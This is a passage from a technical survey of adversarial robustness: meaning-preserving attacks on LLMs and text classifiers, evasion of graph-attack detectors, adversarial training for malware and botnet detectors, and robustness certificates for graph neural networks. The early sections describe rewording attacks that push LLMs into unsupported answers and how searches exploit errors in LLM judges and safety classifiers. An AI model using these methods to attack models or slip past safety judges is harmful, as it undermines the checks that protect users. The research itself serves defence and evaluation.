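The attack could still be very effective after a check on meaning, but only in one direction. Pfründer and colleagues found that the model tended to make general changes that happen to signal truth, while people used cues that the classifier associates with lying. The check was fairly loose, since a three-sentence summary leaves out most of a story's details, and a rewrite could change many of those details without contradicting the summary.

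A stricter rule comes from Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*. Their targets are language models that answer a question using a supplied document. The attacker may reword the question q but not change the document, and succeeds if a model that had answered faithfully now gives an answer the document doesn't support. The original and reworded questions must each imply the other:

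$$\mathrm{Eq}(q, q') = \mathrm{Entail}(q \Rightarrow q') \wedge \mathrm{Entail}(q' \Rightarrow q)$$

Checking both directions catches edits that make a text more specific or more general, such as swapping "kid" for "girl". A language model makes both judgements. The table gives the range of success rates across three datasets and five models in each group; the commercial models date from 2025:

| Attack | How it edits the question | Open models | Commercial models |
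|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Synonym swaps | 0–11% | Not tested |
| GCG | Word swaps chosen by gradients | 0–27% | Not tested |
| PAIR | Rewording by a language model | 4–48% | 12–50% |
| SECA | Rewording, with a meaning check on every candidate | 15–61% | 10–70% |

Word swaps mostly failed, as Morris and colleagues also found, but rewording often worked. The gap is partly due to how the attacks search. Running the strict check on thousands of word swaps would have been impractical, so AutoDAN and GCG used sentence-encoder similarity during the search and applied the strict check only at the end. PAIR and SECA used a language model to check meaning throughout.

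Some of the successes are also less serious than they sound. SECA and the word-swap attacks steered the open models towards the answer "Unable to answer", and 56% of SECA's successes against those models involved a refusal, a hedge or a claim that there wasn't enough information. Against the commercial models, only 23% of its successes did, and faulty reasoning was more common. PAIR's instructions also let it introduce ambiguity and subtle hints, so its results depend heavily on how well the judge detects changes in meaning.

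Random edits do much less damage than this. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, paraphrases and other changes to standard test questions without searching for the most harmful version. The worst kind of word-level edit cut Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy by 6.5 points, while the worst kind of paraphrase cut it by only 0.4. For GPT-5, the losses were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Most paraphrases are therefore fairly harmless, and attacks like SECA succeed by searching for the harmful ones.

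### Language models as judges of meaning

These newer results depend on whether a language model can tell when a text has kept its meaning. To test their judge, Sharma and colleagues had two people rate 150 of the same examples using the same instructions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. On whether the meaning was the same, the judge's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other. That is good enough for comparing attacks that differ as much as AutoDAN and SECA, but the judge and each person still disagreed on a noticeable share of individual cases.

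The answer also depends on what the judge is asked. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making edits that are supposed to preserve meaning, used Llama 3.3 to judge whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same thing. All formatting changes passed, but only 74% of word-level edits did. Romanou and colleagues asked whether an edited question still had the same correct answer and all the information needed to reach it, and 99.8% of cases passed. Their edits were different too, but their standard was much easier to meet. Similarly, readers of TextFooler's edited reviews could give the correct label more easily than they could recover the meaning.

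In the tests of perturber, similarity between text encodings closely tracked the language model judge's verdicts, so it added little as an independent check. Both may be good measures of meaning, or they may make the same mistakes. The judge was paired with edit distance instead, because a high pass rate means little if the texts have barely changed.

A bigger concern is that an attack can exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of the edits that change the meaning, and the attacker tries 20 such edits. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A judge that is accurate on ordinary paraphrases can therefore be much less reliable on those an attack selects. Sultana and colleagues saw Llama make this kind of mistake when it gave high similarity scores to fragments of spam messages.

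Language models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful have an even worse record. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested them on 6,442 human-checked examples from adversarial tests and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Judging harm is a different task from comparing two texts, but these judges had done well on ordinary test sets before facing adversarial ones. Sharma and colleagues at least included the output of their attacks in the human check. When an attack searches against a judge, people need to check a sample of the final edits, because the judge's agreement with people on other texts is weak evidence that it is right about those edits.

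### Graph statistics barely constrain an attacker

Word-swap attacks mostly failed when researchers enforced the rules for text more strictly. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for graphs. It examined four noticeability measures, which each compare a statistic before and after the attack. One is Nettack's likelihood-ratio test on node degrees. The other three apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to the nodes' degrees, homophily scores, and clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other.

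The KS test finds the point where two distributions are furthest apart. If F(t) is the share of nodes with a value of at most t in the original graph, and F′(t) is the share in the edited one, the score is:

$$D = \max_t\, |F(t) - F'(t)|$$

To see whether an attacker could keep these scores low, Jo and colleagues adapted PGD, the attack by Xu and colleagues. On Cora, they used PGD to generate four times as many candidate edits as the budget allowed. They then picked edits from this list one at a time, always choosing the one that kept the noticeability score lowest. They repeated this for each measure, with budgets from 4% to 20% of the edges.

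The scores fell by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect on the GCN's accuracy. For two of the measures, the adapted attack did more damage than the original. PGD can find so many harmful links that an attacker can discard three-quarters of them with little loss of effect.

The measures also failed to detect small attacks. Scores stayed near zero until the attacker had added between 5% and 12% of the original number of edges, and no measure reached statistical significance at the usual 5% level until the attack exceeded 10%. In Cora, 10% of the edges is more than 500 citations.

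This is easy for degrees because the KS test depends only on D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For two graphs of 2,708 nodes, D must exceed about 0.037 to be significant, so about 100 more nodes must cross some point of the distribution in one direction than in the other. Adding one link to a node that has three moves it past only one point, from "at most three" to "more than three". An attacker who adds 264 links, or 5% of the total in Jo and colleagues' version of Cora, changes the degrees of up to 528 nodes. If those nodes are split evenly among starting degrees of one to six, only 88 cross any one point, and D is 0.032, which is too small to be significant.

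The result about significance doesn't apply to Nettack's own rule. Nettack limits its degree statistic to 0.004, while the usual 5% significance level corresponds to 3.84, almost a thousand times higher. A 10% attack might well exceed Nettack's limit, unless the attacker chose edits whose effects cancel out.

### A learned measure of noticeability

Jo and colleagues' alternative, HideNSeek, looks at individual links. It trains a model called LEO to estimate how likely each link is to belong to the original graph. LEO combines three scores for a pair of nodes u and v:

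$$f(u,v) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} a_m(u,v)\, s_m(u,v)$$

One score comes from an ordinary GNN on the edited graph. Another comes from a GNN that first builds its own version of the graph, so it relies less on links that may be false. The third measures how similar the two nodes are, for example in their features. The weights a_m sum to one and can differ for every pair, so LEO can rely more on features for one link and more on structure for another.

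LEO can be trained without the original graph. It treats every link in the edited graph as real and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs as false. Because the attacker added some of those links, each round of training leaves out the lowest-scoring links that LEO had treated as real. This works as long as most links are real and the attacker's links look more like random pairs than like ordinary links.

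HideNSeek turns the link scores into one number, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen original link scores higher than a randomly chosen link added by the attacker. A value of 0.5 means LEO does no better than chance at separating the two, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Suppose three original links score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the attacker's only link scores 0.5. Two of the three originals score higher, so the AUROC is 0.67. The AUROC depends on ranks and not on how many links the attacker added, so a small attack can score as high as a large one.

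LEO distinguished the attacker's links better than 11 other methods in 23 of 28 tests. Against PGD with a 10% budget, its AUROC was 0.87 on Cora and 0.93 on CiteSeer. On graphs of Wikipedia pages, a simple model based on degrees beat it. Jo and colleagues also built a version for node features and compared it with a score based on Nettack's word test. On one feature attack, the word-test score had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.63, not much better than guessing, while the learned version had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94.

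A defender could miss an attack even when its AUROC is high. At an AUROC of 0.87 on Cora, about 665 real citations still look more suspicious than the average false link. Computing the AUROC also requires knowing which links are false, so researchers can use HideNSeek to compare attacks, but defenders can't use it to detect them. The AUROC can't be computed for attacks that only delete links, because there are no added links to rank. Defenders can still use LEO's scores to remove suspicious links, which made GNNs more accurate on attacked graphs.

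HideNSeek was harder to evade than the older measures, but an attacker could still lower its score. In the main test, the attacker added PGD's links in whichever order kept the score lowest, and Jo and colleagues measured how much this lowered the score for the same damage. The reduction was 28% to 85% smaller for HideNSeek than for the next best measure, depending on the graph. This attacker was fairly weak, since it could only reorder a fixed set of links. In another test, where the attacker could choose from four times as many links as it needed, HideNSeek's score also fell less than the others did. An attacker who designed new links specifically to fool LEO could probably do better, since Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks worked better when adapted to particular defences.

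### Why text and graphs differ

The strict rules for text apply to every substitution, whereas the rules for graphs restrict only totals. If five important words in a review have ten allowed synonyms each, an attacker can choose from 11⁵, or 161,051, versions, because each word can also stay unchanged. If a stricter threshold leaves one synonym per word, only 32 versions remain. A rule about a graph's degrees still allows almost any harmful link, provided the attacker offsets its effect on the degree statistic with other edits.

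The text results fit the same explanation. In Morris and colleagues' tests, removing the limit on each word swap restored far more of the attack's success than removing the limit on the whole text. Attacks that rewrite a passage with a language model face only whole-text checks, and they often succeed even when those checks are strict.

Judging each edit separately isn't always enough to stop an attack. S-GAP, for example, kept most of its success even after Li, Zheng and colleagues undid its implausible link changes. The number of acceptable edits also matters. A word has only a few close synonyms, but an attacker could still choose from 27 links for a Cora paper even if only 1% of its possible links were plausible.

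## Does training on unrealistic edits protect against realistic ones?

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of edited inputs, and realistic ones can be slow to make. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed several attacks. One attack on a malware detector took 0.002 seconds per example because it changed only the detector's input numbers. Another took 45 seconds per example because it altered real programs and ran them to check that they still worked. For 1,500 examples, the first attack would take three seconds and the second about 19 hours.

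If training on unrealistic edits protects against realistic ones as well as training on realistic edits does, a defender can use a simple edit budget even if it doesn't match what attackers do. Realism would then matter for estimating the danger, but much less for defence. If it protects less well, the defender has to know which edits attackers will make.

### Text, botnets and malware

A year before their study of human readers, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on three kinds of data. For each, they trained one model on unrealistic edits and another on the same number of realistic ones, then attacked both with realistic edits.

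For text, they treated synonym swaps as realistic and random character changes, such as "pKorly executed comedy", as unrealistic. An automatic proofreader caught 87% of the successful character edits but only 7% of those made by TextFooler, a synonym attack. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one pass through the ordinary data and four passes through edited texts, with new edits in each pass. The table gives the share of attacked texts that each model classified correctly. PWWS is a second synonym attack, which none of the models had trained on.

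| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on character edits | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| MR | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

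Training on the character edits gave 12% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler's edits did, and extending the training to 20 passes didn't close the gap. Training on TextFooler's edits also helped against PWWS. Morris and colleagues had found no significant benefit from adding such examples to the training data, possibly because they made their examples only once.

The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are debatable here. Readers often doubted that TextFooler's edits kept the meaning, and people who post abuse do misspell words to get past filters, so character edits may well be the more realistic kind for offensive tweets. The results better support the claim that training on one kind of edit only partly protects against another.

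The second case was a detector for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The detector uses statistics about network traffic that must be consistent with each other. For example, total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes one statistic and then adjusts the related ones to match. The unrealistic attack, PGD, follows the gradient and ignores these rules, and none of the examples it produced satisfied them.

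Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a neural network for ten passes through the data, generating new edits throughout. With ordinary training, the detectors for three botnets caught 0%, 71% and 85% of the botnet traffic that FENCE had disguised. After training on either FENCE or PGD edits, they caught all of it. PGD training also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less than FENCE training did.

However, this test counted only botnet traffic, which made up less than 1% of the training data. A detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues checked how well the detectors ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic, but a ranking doesn't show how many false alarms they raised. For one botnet, the ranking was right only 64% of the time even before adversarial training, compared with 50% for guessing.

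In the third case, the target was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that detects malicious Windows programs from 24,222 features. The realistic attack, AIMED, makes ten changes to a program file and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works. The unrealistic attacks changed only the features. One of them, MoEvA2, came in two versions, with and without rules about which combinations of features are possible. Dyrmishi and colleagues altered 1,500 malicious programs with each attack and retrained the detector once on the enlarged data:

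| Attack used for training | Examples that satisfied the rules | AIMED's malware caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.3% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.8% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 75.4% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 75.8% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.2% |

Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples made no difference. MoEvA2's examples all satisfied the known rules and still gave no protection, whereas PGD's worked in the botnet case despite breaking them. It therefore seems to matter more whether the training edits resemble the attacker's edits than whether they are possible in the real world.

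### Why the results differed

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the edits in three ways. They measured whether the realistic and unrealistic edits moved an input in the same direction, using cosine similarity, and which features each attack changed. They also measured how far each attack moved the input:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, x')}{D(x, x_{\text{near}})}$$

D is the straight-line distance, and x_near is the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. For text, D is the distance between the model's internal representations of the sentences, because words have no natural distance.

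| Data | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware, with PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

They conclude that unrealistic edits help when they change the same features as the realistic ones, in a similar direction and with similar aggressiveness. Both botnet attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature. For malware, AIMED changed many features that describe which system functions a program uses, while MoEvA2 changed only byte frequencies.

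Direction and distance fit the malware results well, but they can't explain why protection was complete for botnets and only partial for text, since the edits to text were at least as well matched in aggressiveness. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that TextFooler's examples were more spread out, so character edits missed some of the model's weaknesses. But their measure of spread is a sum of distances, so it also grows with the number of successful examples. For malware, the published standard deviation of 629 appears beside MoEvA2's average of 0.02, which is impossible for a quantity that is never negative. It probably belongs to AIMED, in which case a few extreme examples account for much of AIMED's average.

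Another possible reason is that the perturbation sets overlapped more in some cases than in others. In the botnet case, both attacks had the same limit on total distance, so PGD could in principle reach any point that FENCE could. Character edits rarely turn a word into its synonym, and the feature attacks on malware stayed much closer to the original than AIMED did. Even where the sets overlap, training still has to find the harmful edits.

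Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) later found a similar result for malware in *How to Train your Antivirus*. They studied a component of a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program did when it ran. Their attack learned by trial and error to alter these reports, using only changes that a malware author could cause. For example, it could add or rename files, but not remove the record of a file that the program needs. The researchers alternated between attacking the model and retraining it for 15 rounds, then trained a new attacker from scratch to look for remaining weaknesses.

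With up to 1,000 changes per report, about the number of entries in an average report, the attack initially succeeded 73.8% of the time. Gradient-based adversarial training lowered that only to 72.2%, while training on feasible changes lowered it to zero. The new attacker could still make only the same kinds of changes, so this doesn't show that the model would resist other kinds.

Their method also makes realistic training faster, because a defender only has to create reports that working malware could produce, not the malware itself. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that running every altered program would have taken about seven years on their equipment, whereas editing the reports directly took 45 hours.

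### A flaw in earlier tests on graphs

For graphs, the closest test is in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, which Gosch also led. It compares training with and without a limit on the edits to each node. The paper first addresses a flaw in how earlier work measured the benefits of adversarial training.

Researchers had usually trained a model on a graph that already contained the test nodes, without their labels, and then let an attacker change the edges. In this setting, a model can store the clean graph during training and use it instead of the graph it receives later. Its accuracy under attack would then be the same as on the clean graph, but it would have learned nothing about resisting edits to a new graph.

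Something close to this happened with the training method of Xu and colleagues, which included self-training, in which a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those predictions. The predictions came from the clean graph and covered the test nodes, so the second model could learn to classify those nodes without relying on the edges. Most of the reported robustness came from self-training, and adversarial training without it could make a GCN less robust. With a more flexible GNN, the same procedure gave 82.0% accuracy on Cora before an attack and 81.4% after the attacker made as many changes as the graph had edges.

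The new tests therefore kept the test nodes out of the training graph and added them only afterwards. They also used GPRGNN, a model that can learn how much to rely on the graph:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H\Big)$$

H contains class scores that a small neural network computes from each node's own features. Multiplying H by Â k times spreads the scores k links outward, and training sets the weight γ_k for each distance k. A GCN's averaging is fixed, so adversarial training has less to adjust.

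### Training with and without per-node limits

LR-BCD, the version of PR-BCD with per-node limits, caps the edits at each node at half its number of links, rounded down. It changes the step that brings the edits back within the budget:

1. Sort the candidate edits from most to least promising.
2. Accept each one only if the total budget and the budgets of both its nodes have room for it.
3. Stop when the total budget runs out.

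Suppose the best candidates are c–d, c–e and a–b, in that order, and each node can be part of at most one edit. The attack accepts c–d, rejects c–e because c is already part of an edit, and accepts a–b. Sorting is fast, so the attack can run at every step of training.

The table gives GPRGNN's accuracy when LR-BCD could change 25% of the edges around the test nodes. Both kinds of adversarial training used a 20% budget and included self-training, which no longer leaked information about the test nodes because they were absent during training.

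| Dataset | Ordinary training | Self-training only | Adversarial, with per-node limits | Adversarial, total budget only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% | 68.5% |
| Cora | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Cora-ML | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| PubMed | 54.0% | 61.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |

Adversarial training clearly helped, though self-training alone accounted for 38% to 71% of the total gain. A GCN gained less. On Cora-ML, its accuracy under the same attack rose from 48.5% to 59.4%.

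Training without per-node limits protected about as well against the limited attack as training with them. On three of the four graphs, it did slightly better against both attacks, although the differences under the limited attack are small compared with the variation between runs. According to the paper's main text, each kind of training works best against its own attack, but that is based on the fourth graph, CiteSeer. Training with per-node limits was 3 to 9 points worse when the attacker had no such limits. This pattern is expected if the looser set of allowed edits contains the stricter one.

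For these citation graphs, training on a simple budget was enough for the model to resist the more realistic attack, but it did so largely by ignoring the graph. Without per-node limits, training gave substantial weight only to even numbers of steps, mainly zero and two. Two steps can lead to a neighbour and back, so these terms mostly carry information about the node itself. With the limits, the model kept using information from each node's neighbours.

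Accuracy on unedited graphs was only slightly lower without the limits (by at most 2.6 points), because a paper's words already reveal much about its topic. Ignoring links could do more harm where links carry most of the information, and it also makes a model over-robust.

The gains were also much smaller on the citation graph with 169,343 papers. Training with a 5% budget raised GPRGNN's accuracy under a limited attack on 10% of the edges from 52.3% to 53.5% when the training edits had per-node limits, and to 52.7% when they didn't. Under the unlimited attack, the same training lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 48.4% with the limits and to 44.4% without them. Training with per-node limits and a 10% budget worked better, and the attacker then needed twice as many edits to push accuracy below that of a model that doesn't use the links.

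### Language models and graphs with text

Developers of large language models face the same choice. Searching for the most harmful words to add to a prompt takes too long to repeat throughout training, so *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) instead shifts the vectors that represent the words by at most a small distance ε. These edits are unrealistic because, as *MixAT* (2025) points out, the changed vectors generally don't correspond to any words an attacker could type.

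The broadest recent comparison is *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, which covers models that rank search results and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. An attack on a search model succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first. The training edits included changed vectors, crude typing errors, word swaps chosen by gradients, and inserted sentences. For most of the text edits, training adds a penalty whenever an edited text x′ gets a higher score s than the original:

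$$\max\big(0,\ s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

Training on one kind of edit often failed to protect against others. For instance, training on changed vectors or word swaps did not protect well against inserted text. Training on paraphrases, the most natural edits in the study, gave only limited robustness. Combining changed vectors, typing errors, word swaps and insertions worked better, sometimes even better than training only on the kind of edit the attacker used. The combination could also improve performance on ordinary texts. For language models, covering several kinds of edit therefore seems to matter more than making each one natural.

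Results for text-attributed graphs are less clear. *TrustGLM* (2025) tested two models that combine a language model with a graph, training one on altered graph representations and the other on altered inputs to its GNN. The effect on resistance to edge edits varied with the model and dataset. Training one of the models on additional altered texts recovered only part of the accuracy lost to text edits.

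Better text features may help without any adversarial training. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, GNNs that used features from language models lost less accuracy than a baseline with simpler features, whether the attacker had edited the links or the text. These attacks changed the data before training, so the result doesn't show how well such models would resist readable fake papers added after training.

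## Certificates that compute the worst allowed edit

Adversarial training can make a model harder to attack, but it doesn't show that no harmful edit remains. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks and certificates as bounding a model's robustness from opposite sides. An attack that succeeds with three edits shows that the model withstands at most two. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, but a certificate proves that it withstands at least a given number of edits, whichever edits the attacker chooses.

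### The worst-case margin

The methods below all work with a margin, which is the score of the predicted class y* minus the score of a rival class y. The worst-case margin is the lowest value that the margin takes anywhere in the perturbation set:

$$m(y^*, y) = \min_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \big[f(x')_{y^*} - f(x')_{y}\big]$$

If it is positive for every rival class, no allowed edit changes the prediction. In the formula, y* can be either the correct class or the predicted class. Experiments often use the predicted class, so a certificate can also cover a wrong prediction.

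In the five-paper graph, with citations a–b, b–c and d–e, the GCN gives paper c a margin of 0.34 for neural networks over genetics. Suppose the attacker can change the words of paper a, which is two links away, and nothing else. Paper a contains both "neuron" and "gene", and each has a weight of 1/6 in c's scores. Deleting "neuron" lowers the margin by 0.17 and deleting "gene" raises it by 0.17, so the worst case is:

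$$0.34 - \tfrac{1}{6} = 0.17 > 0$$

This proves that no change to a's words can alter the prediction for c. If the attacker can edit c, no such proof exists, because deleting "neuron" from c lowers the margin to −0.08.

On a real graph, nobody can check every case. If 20 papers can affect the target and each has 2,879 possible words, there are more than 10⁴⁸ ways to change 12 of them. Certification methods therefore often compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin, while any particular edit x′ gives an upper bound:

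$$\text{lower bound} \;\le\; m(y^*, y) \;\le\; f(x')_{y^*} - f(x')_{y}$$

A node is certified if the lower bound on its worst-case margin is positive for every rival class. If the upper bound is negative for any rival, an adversarial example exists. Otherwise, the node remains undecided. Given enough time, an exact method leaves no node undecided, because it finds the worst-case margin itself or at least its sign.

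### Word changes in a GCN

Edits that change words but not links are the easiest to certify. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) lets the attacker add or delete up to Q words in total across the target and the papers within two links of it, with a separate limit for each paper.

The main obstacle is the ReLU step. Suppose the allowed edits can move a hidden unit's input u anywhere from R to S. If R and S are both positive, ReLU returns u unchanged, and if both are negative, it returns zero. If R is negative and S is positive, ReLU bends in the middle of the range, which makes the minimum hard to find. Zügner and Günnemann then let the output h take any value in a triangle around the bend:

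$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge u, \qquad h \le \frac{S\,(u-R)}{S-R}$$

The triangle contains every true output and some impossible ones, so the minimum over it may be too low but never too high.

A small case shows what this gains and loses. Let the margin be k + h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(2t), h₂ = ReLU(t), and the allowed edits can move t anywhere from −1 to 3. When t is negative, both outputs are zero and the margin is k. When t is positive, the margin is k + t, so the true worst case is k. A crude bound takes the lowest possible h₁, which is 0, and the highest possible h₂, which is 3, and gives k − 3. With the triangles, h₂ is at most ¾(t + 1), so the margin is at least:

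$$k + \max(0,\, 2t) - \tfrac{3}{4}(t+1)$$

This is lowest at t = 0, where it equals k − 0.75. If k is 1, the triangle bound is 0.25, which proves the prediction is safe, while the crude bound of −2 does not. If k is 0.5, the triangle bound is −0.25, so the method can't certify the node even though its true worst-case margin is 0.5.

Zügner and Günnemann also let words be partly present, with values between 0 and 1. They proved that this doesn't loosen the bound any further, because some worst solution always uses whole words. The result is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear. Every such minimisation has a corresponding maximisation, called its dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the minimum. The method can therefore use a standard solution instead of optimising the dual, which takes about as much computation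 as running the GNN once per class. Optimising the dual raised the average number of word changes that the method could certify by only 0.54 on Cora-ML and 0.18 on CiteSeer.

The dual can also be used to choose which words to change. Running the original GCN on the edited input often confirmed that it was a real adversarial example, so at most 30% of nodes remained undecided at any budget on the three graphs tested.

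Because the bound varies smoothly with the model's weights, training can raise it directly. Zügner and Günnemann added a penalty whenever a node's bound fell below a target. For nodes without known labels they used a smaller target, to avoid making the model too confident in answers that might be wrong. The table gives results for a GCN with one hidden layer of 32 units and a total budget of 12 word changes:

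| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| CiteSeer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

With ordinary training, about two-thirds of CiteSeer's nodes had known adversarial examples at this budget. After robust training, at most 24% could have one, so tighter bounds alone can't explain the improvement.

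*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) also covers changes to node features in GCNs. Its method uses abstract interpretation, which passes a set of possible inputs through the network at once and bounds the outputs. It also certifies the graph's nodes together, because an attacker can produce only one edited graph. Separate certificates can understate how much of the graph is safe, since the worst edit for one node may differ from the worst edit for another.

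### Link changes in models based on PageRank

A change to the links alters how the model combines information, so bounding its effect is harder. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, published the first certificates for such changes by restricting the kind of model. In their main example, a neural network scores each paper from its own words, and the model then averages the scores H with fixed rules that depend only on the links:

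$$\text{margin} = \sum_v \pi_v\,\big(H_{v,y^*} - H_{v,y}\big)$$

The weights π come from personalised PageRank, which models a walker who starts at the target. At each step, the walker follows a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps back to the target. The weight π_v is the share of time the walker spends at paper v. The attacker can't change the scores and can only steer the walker towards papers that favour the rival class.

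If each node has its own limit on changes to its outgoing links, a method called policy iteration finds the worst graph:

1. Start with any permitted set of link changes.
2. For each paper, compute its value, which is the total support for y* that a walker starting there would collect before jumping back.
3. At each node, consider adding links to papers whose value is below the average over the node's current links, and deleting links to papers whose value is above it. Make the most harmful changes that the node's limit allows.
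4. Recompute the values and repeat until the set of changes stays the same.

Edits at one node don't use up the edits allowed at another, so these separate choices lead to the true minimum. For any pair of classes, the same edited graph is the worst one for every target. Cora-ML has seven topics, so at most 49 runs are enough to cover all 2,995 papers. With 10,000 links that could be changed, the method finished in a few rounds and a few seconds.

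A total budget for the whole graph makes the problem much harder, because an edit at one node leaves fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that this version is W[1]-hard, so the running time of any exact algorithm probably has to rise steeply with the budget. They instead use a linear program that gives a lower bound, which may leave some nodes undecided. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of links.

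The method also covers label propagation and models that spread word features along the links before applying a linear classifier. Label propagation was less robust than the neural model, which can also use the words. All the models had more certified nodes when the attacker could only delete links than when it could also add them. Robust training raised the share of nodes that could be certified for the neural model by about 13% at the limit used in training.

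Those limits were strict for papers with few links. At the attack strength used in training, a paper's limit was its number of links minus one, so an attacker could not change a paper's only link. At a weaker setting, the limit was the number of links minus five, which ruled out edits to most papers in these sparse graphs. The attacker also couldn't change a set of links that kept the whole graph connected. A high certified share under these rules doesn't mean that papers with few links are safe.

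Lowering the probability that the walker follows a link also made predictions more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. The model then relies less on links, as GPRGNN did after adversarial training without per-node limits.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the certificate to cases where adding a link and deleting one count differently toward the attacker's edit limit. This suits citation graphs, where outsiders can add links but rarely delete them.

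### Link changes in a GCN

A standard GCN gives the link between u and v the weight 1/√(d_u d_v), where d is a node's number of links, including its self-link, so changing one link affects the weights of others. In the five-paper graph, deleting a–b lowers b's count from 3 to 2, which raises the weight of b in c's average from 0.41 to 0.5 even though the attacker hasn't changed b–c. A two-layer GCN applies these weights twice, so the margin contains products of quantities that the attacker can change.

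Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, handle this by treating the weights as the unknowns and working out which values the edit budget allows. They deal with the products using branch and bound, which splits the range of possible weights into smaller pieces and computes a linear bound on each. The bounds get tighter as the pieces shrink. Finding the exact minimum could take too long, but the certificate depends only on its sign, so the search can stop once a bound crosses zero. On Cora-ML, about 80% of searches stopped within 50 rounds.

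Zügner and Günnemann's method covers only deletions. They make the unusual assumption that an attacker has already added links to the graph, so deleting a few links would restore the unknown clean graph. The certificate then shows that the model's prediction would have been the same on the clean graph. It doesn't cover links that an attacker might add later.

Zügner and Günnemann (2020) certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation did. They tested budgets from one deletion up to ten, with at most five per node. Even one deletion could change the prediction for up to 11% of nodes. Adversarial training did not seem to raise the certified share. Only their earlier training method for word changes raised it consistently.

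### Exact verification with integer variables

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) pointed out in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* that existing graph certificates covered either features or links but not both, and that each worked for only a few kinds of model. Their solution was to add random noise. Another approach is to write the whole GNN as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a general-purpose solver.

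Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, do this for GraphSAGE, a type of GNN, in a version that adds up the neighbours' values without dividing by the number of links. A variable a is 1 if a link exists and 0 if it doesn't, and the neighbour's value x contributes z = ax. If x lies between L and U, four linear constraints produce the same result:

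$$La \le z \le Ua, \qquad x - U(1-a) \le z \le x - L(1-a)$$

The first pair forces z to be 0 when a is 0, and the second pair forces z to equal x when a is 1. A similar on/off variable represents each ReLU. The formulation can handle additions, deletions and feature changes together, with total and per-node budgets, although Hojny and colleagues tested only link changes.

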